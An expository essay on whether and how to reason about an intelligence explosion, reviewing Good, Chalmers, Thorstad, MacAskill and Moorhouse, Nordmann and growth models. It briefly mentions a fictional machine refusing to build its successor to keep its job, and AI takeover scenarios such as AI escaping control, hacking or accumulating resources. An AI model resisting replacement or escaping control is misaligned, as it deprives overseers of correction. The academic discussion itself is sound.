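# Costs and Benefits of Reasoning Seriously About an Intelligence Explosion

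## What an intelligence explosion is and what the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a possible process in which AI systems produce more capable AI systems at an accelerating pace, until they far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AI that capable is now called superintelligence. The statistician Irving John Good named the idea of an intelligence explosion and made the standard argument for it around 1960. Writers on the subject have expected superintelligence to bring outcomes ranging from the end of disease and poverty to human extinction.

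Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and some researchers think none will occur. Reasoning about the possibility in advance may help people recognise a danger in time. It may also lead people to take a conjecture more seriously than the evidence warrants, and draw money and attention away from existing harms. The dispute over these effects is partly separate from the dispute over whether an explosion is likely, because someone can want the possibility studied while thinking it improbable, or want less talk about it while thinking it probable.

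### Good's argument, step by step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition mattered to Good, who had already named utopia and extermination as the two possible outcomes in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959).

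The argument takes up three sentences and contains at least six steps, which differ in kind.

1. Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine. This is an assumption, and Good presented it as his opinion: he thought it more probable than not within the twentieth century. A few years before, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had guessed 1978. To get from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one he relied on a guess about price, that doubling the cost would probably do it.
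2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. Hardly anyone denies this. With the definition, it makes the machine a better designer than any human being, though Good compares it with single persons, and large organisations build advanced machines.
3. The machine can design a machine better than itself. This is the inference. The philosopher David Chalmers set it out in full in *The Singularity* (2010): the machine can design something better than anything humans can design, humans designed the machine, so it can design something better than itself.
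4. Each successor can do the same again, and the gains do not dwindle. Good assumed this without arguing for it. An explosion takes many rounds, and step 3 supplies only one.
5. The rounds follow one another quickly. Nothing in Good's three sentences fixes how long a machine needs to design its successor. Chalmers adds a separate premise here, that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain.
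6. The machines do what they are able to do. Good passes from what a machine "could" design to what "would" happen. Chalmers closes the gap with the proviso "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of inclination, and active prevention.

Good considered one objection to his argument, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

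Chalmers regards step 4's assumption as the most crucial one, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. It could fail, he says, if past a certain point a 10 percent gain in intelligence led to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 percent. Every machine would design a better one, as Good said, but there would be no explosion. The thesis might also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. In 1962, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

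The philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic, disputes the same step in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level, but he denies that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect the growth that is supposed to follow. Sceptics can therefore doubt Good's conclusion without finding a fallacy in his argument, and believers need more than that argument to support it, because the two sides disagree about an empirical matter, which is how large each gain is compared with the one before.

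### Improvement, explosion, takeoff and singularity

Much confusion comes from using one word for several processes. Recursive self-improvement, the broadest term, means using AI to build better AI, repeated over successive systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term whether humans do almost all the work or none of it, and whether capabilities explode, progress speeds up by some multiple, or the gains quickly fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the process feeds itself and accelerates.

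AI can speed up AI research without causing an explosion. Suppose an AI assistant makes every researcher twice as productive and nothing else holds them back. A year's progress then takes six months, and so does the next year's, so the pace doubles once and stays there. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who take an explosion seriously, write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that most new technologies give researchers at best a one-off boost. They also describe a case in which the first generation of digital researchers doubles the performance of the next, that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, and each later gain is smaller still. The result is "a flash of improvement that decelerates as soon as it begins". They put the chance that AI-driven software research would accelerate at roughly even.

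Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long it takes. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and as moderate if it lasts months or years. Chalmers required only that each step after human-level AI come within decades. Self-reinforcing growth can still be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, even though each year would add more than the last.

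The word "singularity" has caused the most trouble. In mathematics, a growing quantity has a singularity if it goes to infinity at a definite moment. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, which Ord retells. If computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems take over the design work, each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Outside mathematics, people use the word more loosely. For the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who made it popular with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), it meant essentially the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Chalmers uses it for Good's explosion, with or without infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and he shows that growth can outrun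 every exponential without reaching a singularity. Good himself set a modest standard, explaining in a note to the 1962 essay that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

Two common arguments fail once the terms are distinguished. An intelligence explosion could stop far above human level, so proof that nothing physical can grow to infinity does not refute it. Evidence that AI writes a growing share of AI companies' code does not establish an explosion either.

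Another question is what "intelligence" means. A critic writing for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained after a talk that Chalmers had refused to define his levels of AI. Chalmers does define them in print, the highest as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also shows that the argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only that some capacity, such as programming ability, brings a proportionate ability to create systems with more of it, and that other capacities people care about rise along with it. Whether they do rise is a separate question, and Chalmers thinks scientific ability is likelier to do so than the ability to be happy.

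### Analysis, publicity and avoidance

People who argue over whether to take the intelligence explosion seriously often have different activities in mind. One is technical analysis among specialists. Ord's paper, for example, works out what the most explosive kinds of growth would require, and discusses risks and responses for a few paragraphs before setting them aside.

Public emphasis is the effort to make the idea of an intelligence explosion prominent among voters, officials and investors. One example is Bostrom's comparison of humanity to "small children playing with a bomb", which reached a wide readership through The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Another is MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice to raise awareness now, so that people need less time to catch up when they have to decide.

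Some people know about the idea of an intelligence explosion but deliberately avoid it, because they find it disreputable or fruitless, or think it dangerous to spread. Chalmers suspects that the subject's speculative flavour put academics off. Others overlook the idea. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden told British television viewers that a machine as clever as a human being would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". The possibility of an explosion had apparently not occurred to him, and Good took his remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can miss it altogether.

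Each of these activities has to be judged largely on its own. A sound analysis may help a few dozen specialists but mislead a public that hears only its most dramatic case. A public warning may be justified while the models are still poor, if preparation requires few resources but a long time. Avoiding the subject may be sensible for a scientist whose field has nothing to add, but a serious mistake for a regulator who will have to act. Others may also keep discussing a subject that academics avoid. Chalmers notes that academics largely ignored Good's article, and the discussion went on in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by an independent institute, mostly without the scrutiny that academics might have given it.

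### What has to be weighed

Thinking about an intelligence explosion can make people's beliefs and actions better or worse, and so can ignoring the idea.

| | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Better, if people learn which assumptions the argument depends on and what evidence would count against them. Worse, if a vivid possibility comes to pass for a forecast. | Better, if institutions prepare while they have time. Worse, if money leaves more certain problems, or rivals start to race. |
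| No attention | Better, if the idea is wrong and nobody wastes belief on it. Worse, if people miss early signs or cannot interpret them. | Better, if effort stays on present harms. Worse, if officials face the decisions unprepared. |

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the last of these dangers by imagining the past century's history compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, as saying that a decision within twenty-four hours would have led to a different course, "filled with far more risks". Their example assumes the acceleration that sceptics doubt, so it illustrates how dangerous it could be to be unprepared, but not how likely such an acceleration is.

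Thorstad, however, observes that the hypothesis helped shift charitable giving from global health and development to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Whether that shift was a loss depends on how well founded the concern is. A correct belief can also lead to a bad decision. For example, a government might correctly conclude that the first country to automate AI research would gain a large lead, and cut safety work to get there first.

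### Who holds which view

Those who call for preparation include MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think AI will more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into a decade and want work on institutions and laws to begin beforehand. Chalmers thinks even a small chance of such an event would justify thinking about how to influence it. Others regard the idea as a myth or a distraction. Thorstad thinks its falsity "should be uncontroversial". A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in a report Thorstad quotes, complained of a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes and overlook the wide range of other opportunities and challenges. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as coding, does not show that AI has the other abilities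 it would need to improve itself indefinitely.

A third group accepts the analysis but fears the effects of publicizing it. Their argument can start from a danger Ord describes, that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Spreading that message also gives every competitor a reason to hurry. Ord does not conclude that the analysis should be kept quiet; he publishes his own and suggests requiring AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes them. It is hard to judge how many people belong to this third group, because their view gives them a reason not to discuss it publicly.

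The question became practical in 2026. In May, as Salvaggio recounts, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged. In November, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, the evaluation group METR tentatively attributed most of a recent acceleration at the company to AI assistance. Investors, officials and AI companies now have to act on such reports before anyone knows whether the speed-up will compound or level off.

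## Philosophical arguments about studying an unproven danger

People who must respond to the possibility of an intelligence explosion while the evidence is incomplete have to decide whether to study it, how strongly to believe in it, and whether to spend money or change laws because of it. A strong argument about one of these decisions can have no bearing on another. The best-known objections to taking an explosion seriously are mostly objections to confident belief, spending or legal changes, and several of the critics who raise them call for more study of some kind.

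### Why doubters have a reason to look

Chalmers's practical reason for examining Good's argument was that the stakes are large enough to make even a small chance of an intelligence explosion worth some thought. He also gave a philosophical reason, which holds whatever the chance is. To decide whether a machine could design a better machine, people have to say what intelligence is and whether they can compare it between different systems. They also have to say how intelligence is related to value before they can decide whether to welcome the result.

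He made these arguments without committing to a confident forecast. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one half.

Chalmers suggested that doubters write out Good's argument as premises and a conclusion, see which premise an opponent has to deny, and then ask what follows from denying it. Examined this way, several famous objections to AI do not refute it. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could copy the workings of a brain and still have no mind. Chalmers replies that the argument concerns only behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that the brain relies on quantum processes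 that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that Good's argument does not require the machine to be an ordinary computer, and that people might build artificial systems that use the same processes.

Once those objections were dealt with, the dispute moved to his proportionality thesis, that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence. This is modest progress, because the method shows which premise needs evidence but can't supply that evidence.

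The critic at IEET complained that Chalmers reads too much science fiction and cannot drop the suspension of disbelief it requires. Setting out an argument in numbered premises is a fair safeguard against that, and sceptics could do it too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications rigorously develop the case against existential risk from AI, and that much of the scepticism has appeared in interviews. One of its examples is the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told El País in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative". She may be right, but an interview remark gives others little to check.

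### Preparation that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call for preparation as well as scrutiny. They answer an objection from people who also expect superintelligence. These people argue that only the control problem needs work now, because no other preparation will matter if superintelligent AI escapes human control, and if it stays under control, it can solve the remaining problems itself.

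MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left to more capable AI. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, and they see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. But other dangers would arrive before AI could help with them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company, and would then control the more capable AI that was supposed to restrain it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would come sooner than a takeover by AI acting alone, because a takeover is easier with the help of people who already hold power.

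Human institutions are also slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, political terms last for years, and a company may need months or years to replace its chief executive, so the people in office when an explosion begins may well decide how it goes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

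Their most original point is that rivals can make some deals only while nobody knows who will win, because afterward the winner has no reason to agree. The United States and China could agree that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, because the first fifth is worth far more to a country than the last.

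Thorstad disagrees about timing. He argues that if powerful AI is distant, today's safety research may be as irrelevant to it as safety measures for older rule-based expert systems are to current neural networks. Later generations will also know more and have more money to spend. Both sides can be right, because technical work goes out of date faster than treaties do. The case for early preparation is strongest for institutions and weakest for detailed rules about a world that nobody can describe yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this when they say that someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main intellectual developments.

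A government could accept some of their proposals without much belief in an explosion. They want governments to let civil servants in sensitive posts use the best AI models, which American and British rules made difficult in 2025. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that someone raises the alarm even if progress comes in modest steps. A government can agree to a trigger point even if it doubts that AI will ever reach it.

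### What an answer would be worth

An example with invented numbers shows when finding out more before acting is worthwhile. Preparing for a catastrophe takes 1 unit of resources. The catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units if the world is unprepared and 60 if it is prepared. Its probability is either 0.5 percent or 10 percent, and officials think the two are equally likely.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected cost without preparing | Expected cost with preparing | Cheaper choice |
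|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.3 | Do not prepare |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | Prepare |
| Unknown (average 5.25%) | 5.25 | 4.15 | Prepare |

Preparing costs 1 and saves 40 if the catastrophe happens, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 2.5 percent. Officials who don't know which probability is correct should prepare, at an expected cost of 4.15. If they could find out first, their expected cost would be 0.5 under one probability and 7 under the other, or 3.75 on average. They should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.4 to find out.

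Officials would prepare anyway, so knowing the probability helps them only if the danger is small enough that they can skip the preparations and save the money. In this example, the people most inclined to prepare have the most to gain from a good sceptic. If the two possible probabilities had been 3 and 10 percent, officials would have prepared in both cases, and the knowledge would have been worth nothing for this decision.

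The answer also has to be reliable. If the inquiry pointed to the right probability only four times out of five, a reassuring result would still leave a 2.4 percent chance of catastrophe, just under the threshold. The value of the inquiry would fall from 0.4 to 0.02. No result would justify a change of plan if the accuracy were below about 79 percent, and few arguments about future technology are that reliable.

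Study may also do harm. If public study raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, for instance because it gives competing companies a reason to hurry, the two losses become 1 and 7.3. Their average is 4.15, the same loss officials would face if they learned nothing, so the harm cancels the gain from study. Confidential study might avoid this harm, but it would also lose outside criticism.

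The calculation so far assumes that officials would prepare anyway. If they would otherwise do nothing, their expected loss is 5.25, and public study reduces it by 1.1, even after counting its side effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that few decision-makers recognize the possibility of an explosion. If they are right, the real world is closer to this second case. But preparing without any study would also reduce the loss by 1.1, so the calculation supports study only if study is what gets officials to prepare.

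### When an "if" becomes a "then"

The best-known attack on this kind of reasoning comes from a debate about nanotechnology. In the 2000s, ethicists were discussing brain implants, limitless lifespans and machines that read minds. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) accused them of speculative ethics, by which he meant treating a merely possible future as if it had already arrived. He argued that they began with what would follow if a technology became possible, then forgot the "if" and treated the consequence as needing attention now.

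One of his examples starts from the reasonable claim that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality is already complicit in murder. This version leaves out the chance that the research will succeed, although the accusation depends on it.

Nordmann also objects to treating a trend as a promise of further progress. Paralysed patients using brain implants could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later. The draft minutes of one workshop included a projection that, at this rate, the implants might match natural speech by 2020. He replied that nobody had shown how to get from spelling out letters by concentrating to transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

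Nordmann also criticized an argument of Bostrom's about AI. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well prove false, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann said this slid from "not certainly false" to "as likely as not", and compared it to creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution. The comparison is too harsh, since Bostrom asked readers only to consider the possibility. Progress in AI has also weakened Nordmann's example. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and that two years later they outscored people with doctorates. It is now reasonable to plan for human-level AI by 2050, whatever one thinks would follow it.

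Although one example was badly chosen, some writers do begin with an "if" and later write as though it were settled. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue at length for their "if", but their summary of the challenges says that "over the course of an intelligence explosion, we'll have to make decisions", as though the acceleration were certain, when they consider it about as likely as not. They also discuss what would happen if every copy of an AI system had a vote. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a similar criticism of debates about superintelligence, though they say they take long-term risks seriously. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, objects that human-level AI is introduced as a speculative assumption but ends up as a fixed point to which all other policies must adapt, when policy should help decide whether it will exist.

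The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related complaint in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. He writes that some theorists of existential risk claim to know that superintelligent AI would end human life, and think they can know this without knowing anything about the world into which people release it. He compares this to premature predictions that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. In both cases, the forecasters considered the technology but not what people would do with it.

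Nordmann's other main objection is that speculation wastes ethical concern, which is scarce. He noted that while ethicists debated thought-reading, doctors were already using deep-brain electrodes that could change a patient's mood. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, extend this objection to AI. They fear that people, who have a limited capacity for worry, will worry too much about a vivid story of killer machines and too little about climate change. Experiments would be needed to show whether worrying about one danger really leaves people less worried about another.

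The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, and that whether a topic is speculative is beside the point. If they confined themselves to what is current or likely, she argued, they would leave scientists without guidance and give up some of the most important projects in ethics. She also pointed out that a severe enough outcome can deserve preparation even if it is very unlikely, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already allows for this.

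*Mind the gap revisited* (2009), by Nordmann and the science-policy scholar Arie Rip, replies to Roache and other defenders of early reflection. It argues that they weigh the harm of needless worry against the harm of being caught unprepared, but forget the other work ethicists could have done. This is a good reply, but it accepts Roache's standard of comparing what different uses of attention would achieve. By that standard, being speculative is not in itself an objection, and the remaining disagreement is about quantities that neither side has measured.

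Nordmann and Rip also grant that speculation is part of how ethics works. They ask for reality checks, or closer scrutiny of which promises about a technology are plausible enough to deserve thought. Nordmann had already praised the public response to global warming because people first asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. For an intelligence explosion, the same order would mean first asking whether AI's gains build on one another. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) similarly criticizes attempts to judge the specific consequences of a finished technology when its development has hardly begun.

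His critique is therefore an argument against writing a detailed ethics for a world after an explosion, and against warnings that leave out how uncertain they are. It comes close to recommending the study of whether an explosion could happen at all. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* instead distinguishes basic moral theory, where extreme cases can test a principle, from applied ethics, where they can divert attention from urgent problems. Much of the writing on superintelligence tries to do both, which is one reason its critics and defenders so often misunderstand each other.

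### How much support the growth claim needs

Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are implausible before anyone looks at the specific evidence, carry a heavy burden of proof and need correspondingly strong evidence to deserve much belief. He considers an intelligence explosion such a claim because the acceleration would have to last so long, and he does not think it is enough to show that this is physically possible.

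He adds four reasons to expect a slowdown. First, good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Second, a single obstacle can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a procedure without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times as fast. Third, physical resources run short. Fourth, large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance, for example in chess and weather prediction.

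Thorstad illustrates his warning about extrapolation with a well-known 1960 model, which projected that the human population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth kept accelerating. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also examines Chalmers's evidence for continued growth. Chalmers had suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anybody had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet could not have done what he did. These criticisms are sound, and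 they leave Chalmers with very little support for his most important premise.

The positive reasons for expecting a slowdown are less conclusive. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, if current trends held, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year after it matched human effort, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Thorstad's arithmetic about obstacles also allows a tenfold speed-up, which across research as a whole would mean the century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse want to prepare for.

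It also matters how strong a claim has to meet the burden of proof. Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will come to exceed human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. In a footnote, he sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but says merit serious consideration. A few years of very rapid progress that then levelled off would be consistent with his thesis, but could still overwhelm governments.

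Thorstad's paper, itself one of the more careful studies of the subject, establishes that nobody should yet be confident of an explosion. Low confidence does not settle what to do, because it could mean a probability of 3 percent or of one in a million, and those lead to opposite decisions in the invented example above. Thorstad does draw consequences for how urgent various measures are. For example, he concludes that proposals to bind AI companies to share extreme profits remain important but become less pressing if an explosion is unlikely.

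### Multiplying uncertain steps

Another objection is that an intelligence explosion is unlikely because it requires several uncertain things to happen, and the chance that all of them happen is the product of their separate chances. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies this method to a different event, the arrival by 2043 of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The paper lists ten conditions. Researchers must find the algorithms (60 percent), and the AI must learn faster than people do (40 percent). Running the equivalent of one person must cost less than $25 an hour (16 percent). Somebody must build cheap robots (60 percent) and enough chips and power stations (46 percent). Finally, regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemics and depressions must not derail the project. Multiplying the probabilities of all ten conditions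 gives 0.4 percent.

A result like this is very sensitive to the individual guesses. Ten steps at 60 percent each give a final probability of 0.6 percent, ten at 80 percent give 11 percent, and ten at 90 percent give 35 percent. Small underestimates at every step therefore compound into a large underestimate at the end. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this problem and say that the low odds are "by construction".

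The method failed famously in 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to less than 2 percent overall. Trump won, but that alone proves little, because unlikely things do happen. The stronger evidence is that after Trump had passed four stages, the method still gave him only 25 percent, while prediction markets gave him about 75, according to the reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy*. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably a strong one, so his chances at the fifth should go up. The entry quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people unwilling to give any step a very high probability can make almost anything look improbable by adding steps.

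Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this mistake by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. Their cost estimate now looks too pessimistic. They expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years, and were very unsure how much computing the software would need. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of a given level of AI performance fell 500-fold in under three years. That level was well below a skilled worker's, so the fall does not show that the $25 target is within reach, but it makes their 16 percent estimate hard to defend.

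The more general reply is that several routes may lead to the same outcome. In another invented example, a route has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, so the whole route has a 3 percent chance. With four such routes, all independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 12 percent. If the four routes share four of their five steps, the chance is only 6 percent. Additional routes therefore raise the chance of the outcome much less when they all depend on the same doubtful step.

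There are several routes to human-level AI. Chalmers based part of his case on copying the human brain, which has little to do with the language models that later led the field. It is less clear that there are several routes to an intelligence explosion. Thorstad reviews Bostrom's suggestions for how AI might improve quickly, including better brain emulations, more training data, faster hardware and a single clever insight in software. Nearly all of them need the gains to continue through many rounds, which Thorstad doubts would happen. The single insight is the exception, but he finds no evidence that there is one to be discovered.

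AI could cause a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. Recent arguments for existential risk rely instead on AI systems that hack, accumulate money, influence people or gain access to weapons. Thorstad commends these arguments for trying, but he thinks they still have to show that such systems could destroy humanity. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in Good's argument therefore estimates the risk from only one path to disaster, and the total risk may be much higher.

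None of this is a reason to avoid studying the subject. Breaking a prediction into steps is a way of studying it, and shows researchers which step to examine next. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability at 0.4 percent for 2043, but still write that advanced AI poses a potential existential threat and "is worth worrying about today".

### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Even if an intelligence explosion is improbable, people who defend studying it can point to the size of the possible loss. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues that most people who doubt that superintelligence is possible still give it some small probability, and that once even the tiniest probability is multiplied by infinity, "the math looks to be against skepticism".

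Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify absurd conclusions as well as the study of superintelligence. Philosophers give the example of a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people. However unlikely the story is, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look sensible. If the loss is infinite, a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance of it both give an infinite expected loss, so the method can't rank them. There is also some tiny chance that studying superintelligence will bring about the disaster, so the same calculation also implies that nobody should study it.

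Roache's reply to Nordmann is open to this objection if a severe enough loss can justify preparing at any probability, however small. Chalmers is less exposed. He says that even a small chance is enough, but he asks only for thought, which requires few resources, and the chance he had in mind was not tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds, so they don't need the argument that a small chance is enough. Critics who dismiss all concern about an explosion as a bet on tiny probabilities therefore misdescribe the views of Chalmers, MacAskill and Moorhouse.

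A harder problem is that the probability may be unknown. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* questions whether "risk", which usually means probability times impact, is the right word in such cases. If the chance of a catastrophe could be anything from one in a hundred to one in a million, the expected loss is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand, and a precise figure hides the fact that it is a guess. The invented example avoided this problem by assuming exactly two equally likely possibilities. Real officials don't know the possibilities or their odds that precisely, and they might do better to ask which measures would be worth taking across most of the range.

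Larger stakes strengthen the case for study less than one might expect. If both losses in the invented example are multiplied by a thousand, an unprepared world loses 100,000 units and a prepared one loses 60,000, while preparing still takes only 1 unit. Preparing is then worthwhile at any probability above one in 40,000. Officials should prepare whether the true probability is 0.5 percent or 10 percent, so learning which is correct would not change their decision. If public study still raises the probability by half a percentage point, it now does 300 units of harm. An advocate who stresses the size of the loss therefore gives equally strong reasons to prepare and to be careful about publicity.

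## What mathematical models add and where they mislead

Chalmers and Thorstad both trace the dispute about an intelligence explosion to how large each gain in AI ability is compared with the one before. Mathematical models express that comparison as a number. An equation alone can't settle whether an explosion will happen, but it shows what researchers would have to measure to find out. Some of the models' results would also surprise anyone who knows only the verbal argument.

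### The growth equation

Many models start from a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the level of AI capability, on whatever scale the modeller has chosen, and dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, determines how strongly the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached.

If r is 0, AI improves by the same amount every year, whatever its level. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but the percentage growth rate falls. The percentage growth rate keeps rising only if r is above 1. Good's argument does not distinguish between these cases.

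Suppose that k is 1 per year and A starts at 1. When r is 1.2, the solution of the equation is A = (1 − 0.2t)^−5, where t is in years, and A reaches 3,125 after four years. When r is 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, and A reaches about 19 after four years.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |

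After five years, A is 32 if r is 0.8 and 148 if r is 1. If r is 1.2, the bracket reaches zero and A becomes infinite. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote.

A small disagreement about r therefore becomes a large one about risk. If governments notice a danger when A reaches 100 and can no longer control it when A reaches 1,000, they have more than seven years to respond with an r of 0.8, a little over two years with an r of 1, and about nine months with an r of 1.2. Two advisers who agreed about everything else could recommend opposite policies because their estimates of r differed by 0.4.

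Early data would hardly help them, because after one year the highest level in the table is less than a quarter above the lowest, and rough measurements could easily hide that difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The number could rise above 1 before anyone saw progress accelerate, and progress could also be rapid for other reasons without the number exceeding 1.

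### Where the exponent comes from

The value of r need not be a bare guess. Ord derives it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. In Jones's work, A is the level of technology. In recent models of AI, A is software efficiency, meaning how much work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power.

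The exponent λ (lambda) describes what economists call stepping on toes. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about one and a half times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes fishing out, which means that people find the easy ideas first. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve by about 30 percent.

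With a fixed number of human researchers, A has the exponent 1 − β, which is 0.5 in this example, so percentage growth slows down. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Their number depends on the available computing power, C, and on how efficiently they use it, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, so does δ × C^λ, which replaces k. The returns parameter is r = 1 + λ − β, or 1.1 in the example. Automation adds λ to the exponent because every gain in efficiency also enlarges the research workforce.

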